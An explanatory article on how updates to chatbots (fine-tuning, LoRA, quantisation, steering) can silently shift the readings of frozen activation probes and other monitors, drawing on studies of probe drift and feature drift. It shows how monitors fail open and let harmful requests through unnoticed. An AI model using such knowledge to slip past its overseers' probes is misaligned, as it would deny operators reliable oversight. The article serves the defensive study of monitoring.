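# Whether fixes to learned systems can silently change the signals used to monitor them

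## What does it mean for a fix to change a monitoring signal?

People who operate machine learning systems can rarely observe everything a model does, so they infer its behaviour from measurements called monitoring signals. Examples include an alarm from a small classifier attached to the model, a score on a behavioural test, and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A fix is any change developers make to correct a model's behaviour, whether they retrain the model, edit it or intervene while it runs. The fix and the signal often depend on the same numbers inside the model, so correcting one behaviour can change the signal's reading even if nobody changes the monitor.

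Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests tends to make it also refuse safe requests that only look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question. A company might train its chatbot further to reduce these mistaken refusals, while monitoring it with a probe, a small classifier that flags harmful requests. If the probe raises fewer alarms in the week after the change, users may have sent fewer harmful requests, or the probe may no longer work properly on the new version. The company can't tell which from the alarm count alone.

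The example is hypothetical, but companies do run such probes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a linear probe that screens all traffic to the Claude chatbot and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the probes Google deployed in user-facing versions of its Gemini model. It is less clear how often companies keep the same probe when they change the model it monitors. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, study this arrangement, but they describe it as an assumption.

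### The chatbot, the update and the probe

A neural network turns text into text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Its weights are numbers learned in training, billions of them in a large chatbot, and they stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. At each layer they form a vector, often with several thousand entries. The same weights produce one set of activations for the question about the Python process and another for a question about the weather.

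Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case safe requests with helpful answers. Training all the weights takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze an original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds 131,072. Despite its smaller size, the adapter can change every entry of the matrix the layer uses.

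Quantisation is meant to reduce a model's memory use and running cost, not to correct its behaviour. It stores each weight with fewer bits, say 4 or 8 instead of 16, and the rounding changes the weights slightly. It still counts as an update because the term covers any replacement of the deployed model with a changed version.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector h by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a learned constant b to get a score, s = w · h + b. To build one, engineers run prompts that people have labelled harmful or safe through the chatbot, store the activations from one layer, and fit w and b so that harmful prompts score higher. Probes add little to the cost of the service because they use activations the chatbot has already computed. Kramár and colleagues point out that monitoring every exchange with a second language model of comparable ability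 could double that cost.

The probe flags every prompt whose score reaches a threshold T. In Shire and Kim's setting, the operator chooses T once so that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts, then keeps both the probe and T frozen. The probe's operating point consists of two rates at T: the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign prompts it flags, and the true-positive rate, which is the share of harmful prompts it flags.

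AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random safe one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers often report differences in points of 0.01. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. If an update lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but fewer prompts would reach the threshold T.

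Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 requests a week, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the probe starts with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 70%. It flags 990 safe requests and 700 harmful ones, 1,690 in all. The fine-tuning lowers the probe's scores, so at the same threshold its false-positive rate falls to 0.6% and its true-positive rate to 58%. It now flags 594 safe requests and 580 harmful ones, 1,174 in all. An operator who assumed the old rates still held would conclude that harmful requests had fallen by about three quarters, to roughly 250, because at those rates 250 harmful requests would produce about 1,174 flags. In fact there were still 1,000 harmful requests, and the probe missed 420 of them, up from 300.

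Monitors can also use what a model writes. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another model can search this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce both the chain of thought and the answers on behavioural tests, so it can change these signals too, even though neither is read from activations.

### When behaviour and reading come apart

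To judge what a fix did to a monitor, one has to know whether the monitored behaviour changed and whether the monitor's reading changed. In the example, the monitored behaviour is how the chatbot responds to harmful requests. The reading is best taken on a fixed set of stored prompts, so that a quiet week of traffic is not mistaken for a change in the probe.

| | Reading stays the same | Reading changes |
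|---|---|---|
| Monitored behaviour stays the same | The chatbot still refuses harmful requests and the probe flags the same prompts. The fix did only what its developers wanted. | The chatbot still refuses harmful requests, but the probe flags more prompts than before, or fewer. Operators respond to a change that did not happen, or lose alarms they count on. |
| Monitored behaviour changes | The chatbot now answers some harmful requests, and the probe flags the same prompts as before. Operators see no reason to look. | The chatbot now answers some harmful requests, and the reading moves. Operators have a reason to investigate. |

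A reading is useful only as evidence about behaviour. People rely on a check, made on the old model, that a given reading went together with a given behaviour. A fix harms monitoring when it changes only the behaviour or only the reading, because that check no longer holds.

In the first case, the chatbot has begun to answer harmful requests while the probe works as before. A fix for false refusals could plausibly cause this, because it loosens the model's refusals and may loosen some that were correct. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes one such fix, which trains models on the reasons for a refusal and leaves out the refusal statement itself. It reduced false refusals, with what the paper calls "rare safety compromises". A request for malware is harmful whether or not the chatbot answers it, so a probe that classifies requests can still classify them correctly after the fix. The mistake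 is to infer from a working probe that the chatbot still refuses. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent submission that makes the same point about compressed models. A frozen probe for harmful inputs can keep its AUROC, but this doesn't guarantee that the compressed model still refuses.

When the reading moves and the behaviour does not, the damage depends on the direction. Shire and Kim say that a guardrail fails closed when the share of benign prompts it flags at least doubles, and fails open when that share drops to half or less. If the company blocks whatever the probe flags, a probe that fails closed gives users back the very refusals that the fine-tuning removed. A probe that fails open takes away a safeguard while the chatbot itself still behaves well, so nothing visible goes wrong until the chatbot slips and no alarm follows. (The invented fall from 1% to 0.6% would count as neither, and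 it still let 120 more harmful requests through each week.)

Even when both quantities change, as in the bottom right cell, they can mislead. If the chatbot becomes laxer and the alarm rate happens to fall, an operator could mistake the lower rate for an improvement.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports the measurement closest to the running case. Its frozen probes for distinguishing unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUROC after the models were fine-tuned. However, the fine-tuning used refusal data and did not train the models to refuse less, and the drop in AUROC doesn't show how the models responded to the prompts.

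### What makes the change silent

A change is silent if routine checks do not detect it. After the fine-tuning, the chatbot's developers would measure how often it refuses safe requests and find an improvement. They would probably also run some tests of general ability. If they are careful, they might recompute the probe's AUROC on stored prompts, but AUROC does not change when every score shifts by the same amount. The operators watch the alarm rate, which in the invented numbers falls from 1.69% of requests to 1.17%. If the rate varies that much in an ordinary week, the fall will not trigger an automatic warning, and a team that has just trained its chatbot to refuse fewer safe requests may well have expected fewer alarms.

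So whether a change is silent depends on which checks a company runs. The same shift would be obvious if the company ran a few thousand stored prompts through the old and new chatbots and counted the alarms for each.

### Side effects and training targets

A reading can also change because somebody trained on it. If the developers had added the probe's score to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises, training would have pushed the score down on safe requests. In the running case they trained only on requests and answers, and the score moved because the probe takes its input from a network whose weights had changed. That shift is a side effect, meaning a change that nobody intended the fix to make. Side effects like this can happen because of coupling, which means that two quantities depend on shared weights or activations, so whatever changes one can change the other.

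Researchers try to separate a fix's side effects from its training targets. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trains probes only on the original model's activations, freezes them, and keeps the safety and privacy fine-tuning data separate from the corresponding monitors' data. Shire and Kim removed training examples whose prompts appeared word for word in their frozen sets of prompts, 7,598 from one fine-tuning corpus and 2,243 from another. Removing them rules out the simplest explanation for a changed signal, that the model had trained on the same prompts used to test the probe. The subject matter can still overlap, since data about refusals and a probe for harmful requests inevitably deal with similar things.

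The distinction can be unclear in practice. If a team used the probe to choose its fine-tuning examples, keeping those with low scores, it would make the reading a partial target without including it in the training objective. Deliberate evasion of a monitor, by a person or a model, is a separate subject.

### An older problem in production machine learning

Engineers knew a version of this problem before companies attached probes to chatbots. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the upkeep of models at Google using a software engineering idea, technical debt, which is the extra maintenance work that results from moving quickly. A programmer can normally draw a boundary around a component and rework its inside, as long as what crosses the boundary stays the same. The paper argues that machine learning weakens these boundaries because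 a model's behaviour depends on data and can't be fully specified in advance.

They call the first consequence entanglement. If a model uses features x₁ to xₙ and the distribution of x₁ changes, the weights it gives all the other features may change too. They summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extend it to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection.

A correction cascade begins when a team has a model for problem A, needs a solution to a slightly different problem, and trains a second model to make a small correction to the first one's output. The correction fits the first model as it is, including its errors. If the team stacks several corrections, it can reach a deadlock in which improving any single component makes the whole system worse. A probe is similar because engineers fit it to the chatbot's computations as they were when the probe was trained.

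An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, perhaps by reading predictions from a log file that anyone can open. When the owners improve their model, they can break that system. Sculley and colleagues also describe a case very close to the chatbot's, in which a second model learns to work with a miscalibrated input signal. Someone then silently corrects the signal, which harms the second model even though the correction is right. They add that a decision threshold set by hand may become invalid once the model updates on new data.

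All of this comes from the experience of engineers, and the paper measures none of it. "Everything" is also too strong if it means that every change matters equally. Duan found that frozen probes were almost as accurate after quantisation as before, but often not after fine-tuning. Engineers can use the slogan to decide where to look for trouble, but not to estimate how much to expect.

A monitor is a consumer in this sense, and the probe is especially vulnerable to changes in the model. The consumers Sculley and colleagues had in mind take a model's predictions, which the model's owners at least test before a release. The probe takes activations, which are intermediate results. Developers judge a fine-tuned chatbot by its answers, and two versions can give the same answer through different activations. Duan writes of an "implicit contract" that the representation a probe reads stays stable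 through updates. Even if the developers know the probe exists, nobody has declared how the activations must behave for it to keep working, so no release test checks for that behavior.

Sculley and colleagues suggest a common remedy for unstable signals, which is to keep using a frozen, versioned copy until someone has vetted the new version. For the probe, this would mean running the old chatbot beside the new one to supply activations, which would take about as much compute as the second model that the probe was meant to avoid. This could still work for detecting harmful requests, because a request is equally harmful whichever model processes it. It would not work for detecting something about the chatbot itself, such as an impending refusal or an intent to deceive, because the activations would come from a model that no longer answers users.

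## Why does changing one behaviour move the reading of another?

How far a fix moves a probe's score depends on how much the activation direction that drives the output overlaps with the direction the probe reads, and on how much the training inputs for the fix overlap with the inputs the probe scores. For a single-layer network, a few lines of algebra give the exact change in the score.

### One training step in a single layer

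In this example, a layer turns an input vector x into activations h = Wx. The model's output is a single number, u · h, representing how strongly the chatbot leans towards refusing. The probe's score is w · h. This omits the learned constant, which cancels out of any change in the score, so b can denote an input instead. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 measures their overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

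Suppose the developers train on an input a, "How to kill a python process", to make the chatbot refuse it less. Let g be the slope of the training loss at the output, meaning how fast the loss grows as the output rises. Raising the weight in row i and column j of W raises the output on a by uᵢaⱼ for each unit of increase, so the gradient of the loss is the matrix g u aᵀ. Gradient descent subtracts this matrix multiplied by a step size η:

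W_new = W − ηg u aᵀ

Now the chatbot receives a different input b, a request for help with killing a person. Because aᵀb is just a · b, the step has changed the activations on b by −ηg(a · b)u. The probe takes the dot product of that change with w:

change in the probe's score on b = −ηg(w · u)(a · b)

Let all four vectors have length 1, and let ηg = 1, w · u = 0.3 and a · b = 0.5. The refusal output on a falls by 1, as the developers wanted. The probe's score on b falls by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the harmful request used to score 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, it now scores 0.75 and raises no alarm.

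The refusal output on b also falls, by 0.5, because u overlaps completely with itself. So in this example the fix weakens a correct refusal and lowers the reading that might have drawn attention to the request.

If either overlap is zero, there is no side effect. When w · u = 0, the step still moves the activations on b, but only along a direction that doesn't affect the probe's score. When a · b = 0, the activations on b don't move. If exactly one of the overlaps is negative, the score on b rises.

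### The same effect in a deep network

A chatbot has dozens of layers with nonlinear functions between them, so the algebra no longer gives an exact answer. A first-order estimate has the same form, though. Collect all the network's weights in one long vector θ. Write ∇y(a) for the list of how much the output on a changes per unit of change in each weight, and ∇s(b) for the same list for the probe's score on b. A training step on a changes θ by −ηg∇y(a), and so

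change in the probe's score on b ≈ −ηg ∇s(b) · ∇y(a)

In the single layer, the two gradients are w bᵀ and u aᵀ, and their inner product is (w · u)(a · b). In a deep network, the inner product usually doesn't split into two factors, but it still measures how much the two quantities depend on the same weights. Weights in layers above the probe cannot affect its score, so their entries in ∇s(b) are zero. A fix that changes only those layers doesn't change the probe's readings on stored prompts, however much it changes the answers.

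Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this kind of estimate to study how training on one response changes a model's probability of giving another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the estimate step by step and splits the influence into three factors: the similarity between the two examples, measured by inner products of gradients; the prediction gap, which is the distance between the model's prediction and the training target; and normalisation, which arises because probabilities have to sum to 1. The prediction gap corresponds to g, so training on an example the model already gets right has little effect on anything else.

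*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* measures the model's confidence in a response. Replacing this confidence with a probe's score gives the formula above, without the normalisation factor. The paper also proposes that this influence may explain a type of hallucination in which a fine-tuned model answers question A with phrases or facts from its answer to question B.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, the over-refusal study that supplied the Python example, tests part of this mechanism. The researchers fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They tracked gradient similarity between 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and lookalikes was high from the start and stayed roughly stable. As the formula predicts, refusal spread to the lookalikes, and the models came to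 reject more than 20% of them. Partway through training, the smallest model's probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10%.

The researchers then reduced the overlap by adding a stage, before the refusal training, that pushes the activations of harmful prompts and lookalikes apart at a middle layer. They prove that a weighted overlap of activations, the deep-network counterpart of a · b, limits the gradient similarity under assumptions that include nearly frozen later layers. With the extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the lookalikes in one benchmark, up from 34%, while the share of harmful prompts that got safe responses fell from 95% to 94%. Adding lookalikes to the ordinary fine-tuning data raised the share of lookalikes answered to only 53%.

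That is good evidence for the overlap between inputs, but it doesn't test the overlap between an output and a probe, because both quantities in the experiment are refusals. The extra stage would also be risky for a probe at that middle layer, since it deliberately rearranges the activations the probe takes as input.

The estimate leaves out terms that grow with the square of the change in the weights, so it is reliable for one small step. A fine-tuning run takes many steps, and the gradients change during it. Common training algorithms such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight separately, so the weights do not move exactly along the gradient.

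How much this matters depends on how far the weights move. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) shows that if training penalises distance from the original weights, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a neural tangent kernel, a table of such gradient inner products. Ren concedes that this approach is limited in capturing how networks of realistic size learn new features. The estimate should therefore work best for a light fix and worst for long training that gives the model new abilities.

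The same reasoning applies to changes that involve no training. Any small change Δθ moves the score by about ∇s(b) · Δθ. There is no reason to expect rounding errors from quantisation to align with the probe's gradient, so their effects on the score should mostly cancel. This is consistent with Duan's finding that probes lost little accuracy after quantisation.

### More features than dimensions

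A probe for one property can overlap with the direction behind a different one simply because the network has run out of room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word feature for a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. An image model might have a feature for floppy ears, for instance. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Their directions then can't all be perpendicular, and when one feature is active the readings of others change too. They call this interference. (Engineers know a similar effect between neighbouring wires as crosstalk.)

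Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. In one experiment, the networks had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network gains more from representing all five than it loses to interference. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trade-off in this model, with features overlapping more as more of them share the same space.

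A smaller example shows what superposition could do to a monitor. Place three features of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose a model represents three features as unit vectors spaced evenly in a plane, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. Let f₁ be the tendency to refuse, f₂ harmfulness, and f₃ an unrelated feature. A probe measures harmfulness by taking the dot product of the model's activations with f₂. A company then reduces refusals by steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations while the model runs. If it subtracts 2f₁ from every activation vector, the probe's reading changes by −2 × (−0.5) = +1. A benign prompt that scored 0.1 now scores 1.1, above the probe's threshold of 0.8, although the prompt is no more harmful than before.

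The three vectors sum to zero, so subtracting 2f₁ is the same as adding 2f₂ and 2f₃. Removing refusal in this plane therefore always adds harmfulness.

Training can lead the toy model to arrange its features this way because the network passes its recovered values through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When only f₁ is active, with a value of 1, the recovered value for f₂ is −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Negative overlap therefore causes no error as long as one feature is active at a time, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks learned it rather than positive overlap where possible. Subtracting f₁ makes the interference positive, so the ReLU lets it through. A linear probe has no ReLU, so it picks up interference of either sign.

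Engineers could keep the steering from affecting the probe by choosing a direction perpendicular to f₁, such as (0, 1). But this probe reads 0.87 for f₂ and −0.87 for f₃, so a prompt containing both would look as though it contained neither. No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both f₁ and f₃.

Elhage and colleagues warn that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Are the overlaps large enough to matter?

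Accidental overlaps are small in a chatbot because it has thousands of dimensions. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If both overlaps in the training example were that small, the probe's score would change by 1/4,096 instead of 0.15. Subtracting 2f₁ would move the reading of f₂ by about 0.03 instead of 1. The model also wouldn't run out of nearly perpendicular directions, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If real features were spread out like this, most fixes would barely change the readings of most probes.

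This objection holds when the fix and the monitor deal with unrelated things, but often they deal with related ones. To find a refusal direction, researchers commonly take a chatbot's average activation on harmful prompts and subtract its average on harmless ones. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. A company that trains a probe for harmful requests fits it to the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The refusal direction and the probe's direction may not be identical, but there is no reason to expect their overlap to be as small as 1/64.

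Inputs also have a lot in common. Suppose every input vector has length 1 and contains the same component of length 0.7, while the rest is random. Then a · b is about 0.49 for any two inputs, even if their subjects are unrelated. A chatbot's inputs plausibly share such a component, because the software wraps each request in the same template. Training on one prompt would then move the scores of all prompts by nearly the same amount.

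Small effects can also accumulate. If 1,000 training examples each lower a score by 1/4,096, the total drop is 0.24. With random signs, the changes would mostly cancel and leave about 0.008. The total depends on whether the changes agree in direction, and fine-tuning examples all push towards the same goal.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measures how concentrated the changes are in Gemma 3 1B, a small model with 1,152 dimensions at each layer. It compares activations before and after fine-tuning separate copies on logical inference, arithmetic, tool use and refusing harmful requests. At layer 7 of 26, one direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variance in the change for the first three tasks, and 89% for refusal. At layer 22, the leading direction accounted for 17% to 33%. If the change had been spread evenly over all dimensions, each direction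 would have accounted for less than 1%.

So at least in this model, the effects of fine-tuning are not scattered at random, and the reading of a probe that overlaps with the leading direction should change considerably. Chopra subtracted the average change before calculating these shares, so they leave out any shift common to all inputs, which might be large or small. He also trained no probes, so we can only infer how much actual monitors overlap with such directions.

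### Shifts that a new probe can undo

The same drop in a probe's score can have different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. A translation adds the same vector to every activation, which shifts every score by the same amount. A rescaling multiplies all activations by the same factor. A rotation turns them, so the frozen probe measures a different property or a mixture of several. In all three cases the information is still in the activations.

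In a small example, a harmful prompt has activations (1.0, 0) and a safe prompt has (0.1, 0). The probe reads the first number and raises an alarm at 0.8.

| Change to the activations | Frozen probe's score, harmful prompt | Frozen probe's score, safe prompt | What restores the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 | Nothing needed |
| Translation: subtract 0.3 from the first number | 0.7 | −0.2 | A lower threshold |
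| Rescaling: multiply by 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 | A lower threshold |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | A new probe that reads the second number |
| Erasure: set the first number to 0 | 0 | 0 | No probe can |

The translation and the rescaling preserve the ranking, so only the alarm fails. A translation in the other direction would cause false alarms. After the rotation, the frozen probe can't distinguish the prompts, but a new probe can. This is drift, meaning the activations still encode the property but the frozen probe no longer reads it correctly. Translation and rescaling also cause drift when they move scores across the threshold. The last row shows erasure, meaning the activations no longer encode the property.

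Rotation and erasure give the frozen probe the same scores, so an operator cannot tell from its readings alone which has happened. The operator can find out by training a new probe on the updated model. If the new probe works, the model still encodes the property, but no longer in the way the old probe measures. If it fails, the property may be gone, or the model may encode it in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

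Real updates mix these types. In the single layer, a training step moves the activations on b by −ηg(a · b)u. The part of a · b that is the same for all inputs produces a translation, and the part that varies moves some inputs further than others, which can change their ranking.

Directional ablation, a form of steering, comes close to erasure by design because it removes the whole component of an activation along a chosen direction. If the company ablates the refusal direction, a harmfulness probe that reads along that direction loses its signal. A new probe could recover the signal only if other directions carry the same information.

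### Does fine-tuning keep the old features?

If fine-tuning mostly reuses features a model already has, the readings of frozen probes would tend to drift, and retraining the probes would repair them. Researchers study this with sparse autoencoders, which express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction represents a feature.

Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as chatbots. They then applied the dictionaries to the chat versions of the same models. The dictionaries still reconstructed the chat activations, with a 7% to 9% loss in quality, but the features in use had changed. On the 13% to 17% of word fragments where the base and chat activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active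 in both.

Feature drift means that existing features become active in different contexts. This is a claim about features, not about any probe. In a test case on refusal in Gemma-2-2B, the base model and the chat model each had a list of the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists.

They then built a direction from each list of features and ablated it in the chat model. Ablating the direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while ablating the one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. So the chat model refuses largely through features that its base version already had but did not use much for harmful prompts.

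A harmfulness probe trained on the base model would probably give weight to the wrong features in the chat model, while one trained on the chat model should do well. A probe for an unrelated property might also start flagging harmful prompts if it relies on a feature that the model learns to use for refusal during fine-tuning.

This conclusion has limits. Turning a base model into a chatbot is a much bigger change than most fixes. On the word fragments where the two models' activations differed most, the dictionaries' reconstruction error was still 30% to 70% as large as that difference. The 64 features from the chat model reproduced the refusal direction only roughly, with an overlap of 0.51. Fine-tuning could therefore also have created new features, and Galichin and colleagues cite research that found features for tool use and apologies that are specific to fine-tuned models.

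Chopra examined a change closer in size to a fix, with 2,000 training examples for most tasks. The average overlap between the raw activations before and after, with lengths set to 1, never fell below 0.96. But when he expressed the activations through a dictionary trained on the original model, the overlap fell as low as 0.557. The two figures are compatible because two vectors of equal length with an overlap of 0.96 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either of them. That is enough to change a probe's score if the difference lies along the probe's direction. A developer who checked only the raw activations could easily conclude that little had changed.

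To see which features the training had disturbed, Chopra added the main directions of change to the original activations and recorded which features switched on or off. A language model then sorted these features by topic. At layer 22, code-related features made up 40% of them after training on logical inference and 25% after training on arithmetic, though neither task involves programming.

This looks like a side effect that would worry an operator, but the lists are short. Chopra lists ten features for each direction he examined, so the percentages stand for 4 features out of 10 and 5 out of 20. His claim that safety training acts mostly on early layers has the same weakness. It compares 30 features at layer 7 with 10 at layer 22, but those counts differ only because he examined three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

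## Do probes on a model's internal activations still work after an update?

Duan tested frozen probes on two chat models after twelve kinds of update to measure how many working probes fine-tuning breaks, which can't be determined by counting the features it disturbs. Fine-tuning lowered the frozen probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in almost half of the cases, but new probes trained on the updated models worked nearly as well as the old ones had before the update.

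### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan built four monitors for each of the two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have about 2 and 7 billion parameters. One monitor separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, one detects personal information, and one recognises high-stakes situations in prompts written from templates. The fourth, "refusal-compliance", uses XSTest, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe lookalikes. Despite its name, it classifies prompts rather than predicting whether the chatbot will refuse, so it is the closest of the four to what the company with the over-cautious chatbot needs.

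Each monitor had up to 1,000 labelled examples, 70% of them for training. The probes took as input the activations at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or a fragment of one), at six layers. Duan trained five probes for every combination of model, monitor and layer, each on a different random portion of the training examples.

Five of the updates were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, on safety data and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights, so that the model stores W + BA as a single matrix. The last was a QLoRA adapter, trained on the safety data on top of a model already quantised to 4 bits.

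Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan set two criteria before the full run. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a probe has failed if its AUROC ends below 0.70. Only probes with a starting AUROC of at least 0.75 counted, and every probe met that threshold.

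| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit and 4-bit (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
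| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning persisted when Duan varied the cutoff for a big drop from 0.03 to 0.07. The share of big drops stayed below 7% for quantisation as a whole and above 35% for every kind of adapter. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantisation to preserve a model's outputs, which seems to preserve the activations as well, while nothing in fine-tuning keeps the activations from changing.

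The two LoRA rows agree, as expected, because a merged adapter computes the same function as a separate one apart from rounding. They confirm that how a company serves its adapter makes no difference, but they aren't independent evidence. QLoRA looks worst, but the comparison is uneven because its adapter was trained only on safety data, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training data.

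The evidence is also thinner than the number of cells suggests. Duan fine-tuned each model four times, so all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight training runs. The 95% confidence interval for LoRA, 39.8% to 47.0%, treats the cells as independent, although the scores of five probes with overlapping training data at the same layer will mostly rise and fall together. The difference between quantisation and fine-tuning is wide enough to hold up despite these problems, but the results are a poor basis for predicting that 43% of another company's probes will break.

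### Why some monitors break more often

Over all updates, Duan found big drops in 57.1% of cells for the privacy monitor, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high stakes and 7.9% for refusal-compliance. These averages include quantisation, which accounts for a third of the cells but only 16 of the 768 big drops. After fine-tuning alone, the rate must therefore be at least 82% for privacy and at most 12% for refusal-compliance. About 43% of the fine-tuned privacy cells ended below 0.70, but privacy probes also started closer to that level, with a median of 0.85 compared with 0.95 for harmfulness.

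Duan offers two reasons why the privacy probes are weak. The property is narrow, so it may occupy minor directions in the activations that fine-tuning easily displaces, and some of the adapters were trained on text containing personal information. The second reason can't explain much, because in Duan's later repair tests privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 of AUROC under each of three updates, whether the training data concerned privacy or safety. The results for the harmfulness probes are more consistent with an effect of overlapping subject matter, since they lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter and more under safety training.

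More surprisingly, safety training barely hurt the refusal-compliance probes, even though refusals and unsafe prompts are closely related. These probes may have held up because they started at a median AUROC of 0.993. If the two classes are far apart, their scores can shift a good deal before the ranking gets worse.

Bakker and Louizos give a reason not to rely on this stability. They followed Duan's set-up with XSTest prompts on Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on refusal data, and found that frozen probes lost 5 to 10 points. In Duan's repair tests, the median loss for this monitor was 0.1 to 1 point. The two studies share a model, a prompt collection and a kind of training data, so the difference probably comes from details such as the layer or the amount of training, and an operator can't know which result applies.

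AUROC can also understate the practical loss. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC falls by only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts it catches falls by a median of 12 percentage points, with the threshold reset so that it again flags 1% of low-stakes prompts.

All of this evidence comes from small open models and prompts collected for research. Most of the papers on the question are preprints, and none of their experiments tests a company's own monitor before and after the company updates its chatbot.

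### Does the model lose the information?

Retraining can fix a probe that broke because the signal drifted, but not one that broke because the update erased the signal. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells and compared their AUROC with the frozen probes' AUROC. The median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if an update had lowered a probe's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80, that recovery would bring it back to 0.898.

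This is good evidence of drift for the monitors Duan tested, but they are an easy test case, because whether a prompt is harmful depends on its words, and a model that still understands its prompts has to represent those words somehow. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that on many public safety datasets a probe comes close to its best performance with only 32 labelled examples. On the datasets in this group that Wu and Wei could check, a classifier that only counts words could predict the labels. A new probe might recover its accuracy on such data by detecting vocabulary, even if the model had lost some finer distinction.

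Wu and Wei therefore built harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false twin has "United States Marine Corps" instead. They trained probes on 20 base models, with up to a million labels each, and measured probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC. On true and false statements, the lowest error that a Qwen2.5 model with N billion parameters could reach followed

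E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

so doubling the model's size cut the error by about 14%. With D labels, the error was roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

The second term is the part of the distance from random guessing the probe has yet to cover. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels, 0.86 with 10,000 and 0.90 with 100,000. A team that retrains a probe for a subtle property with too few examples could easily mistake the probe's poor result for erasure.

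Wu and Wei also compared base models with their post-trained (chatbot) versions. Newly trained probes had lower error on the post-trained version at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They also had lower error on post-trained OLMo-3, where the improvement had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B were exceptions, with errors about 0.005 above the line for base models. So even heavy training seems to leave the difference between true and false statements readable, and often makes it clearer. Wu and Wei did not test frozen probes, so these results don't show whether those would still work.

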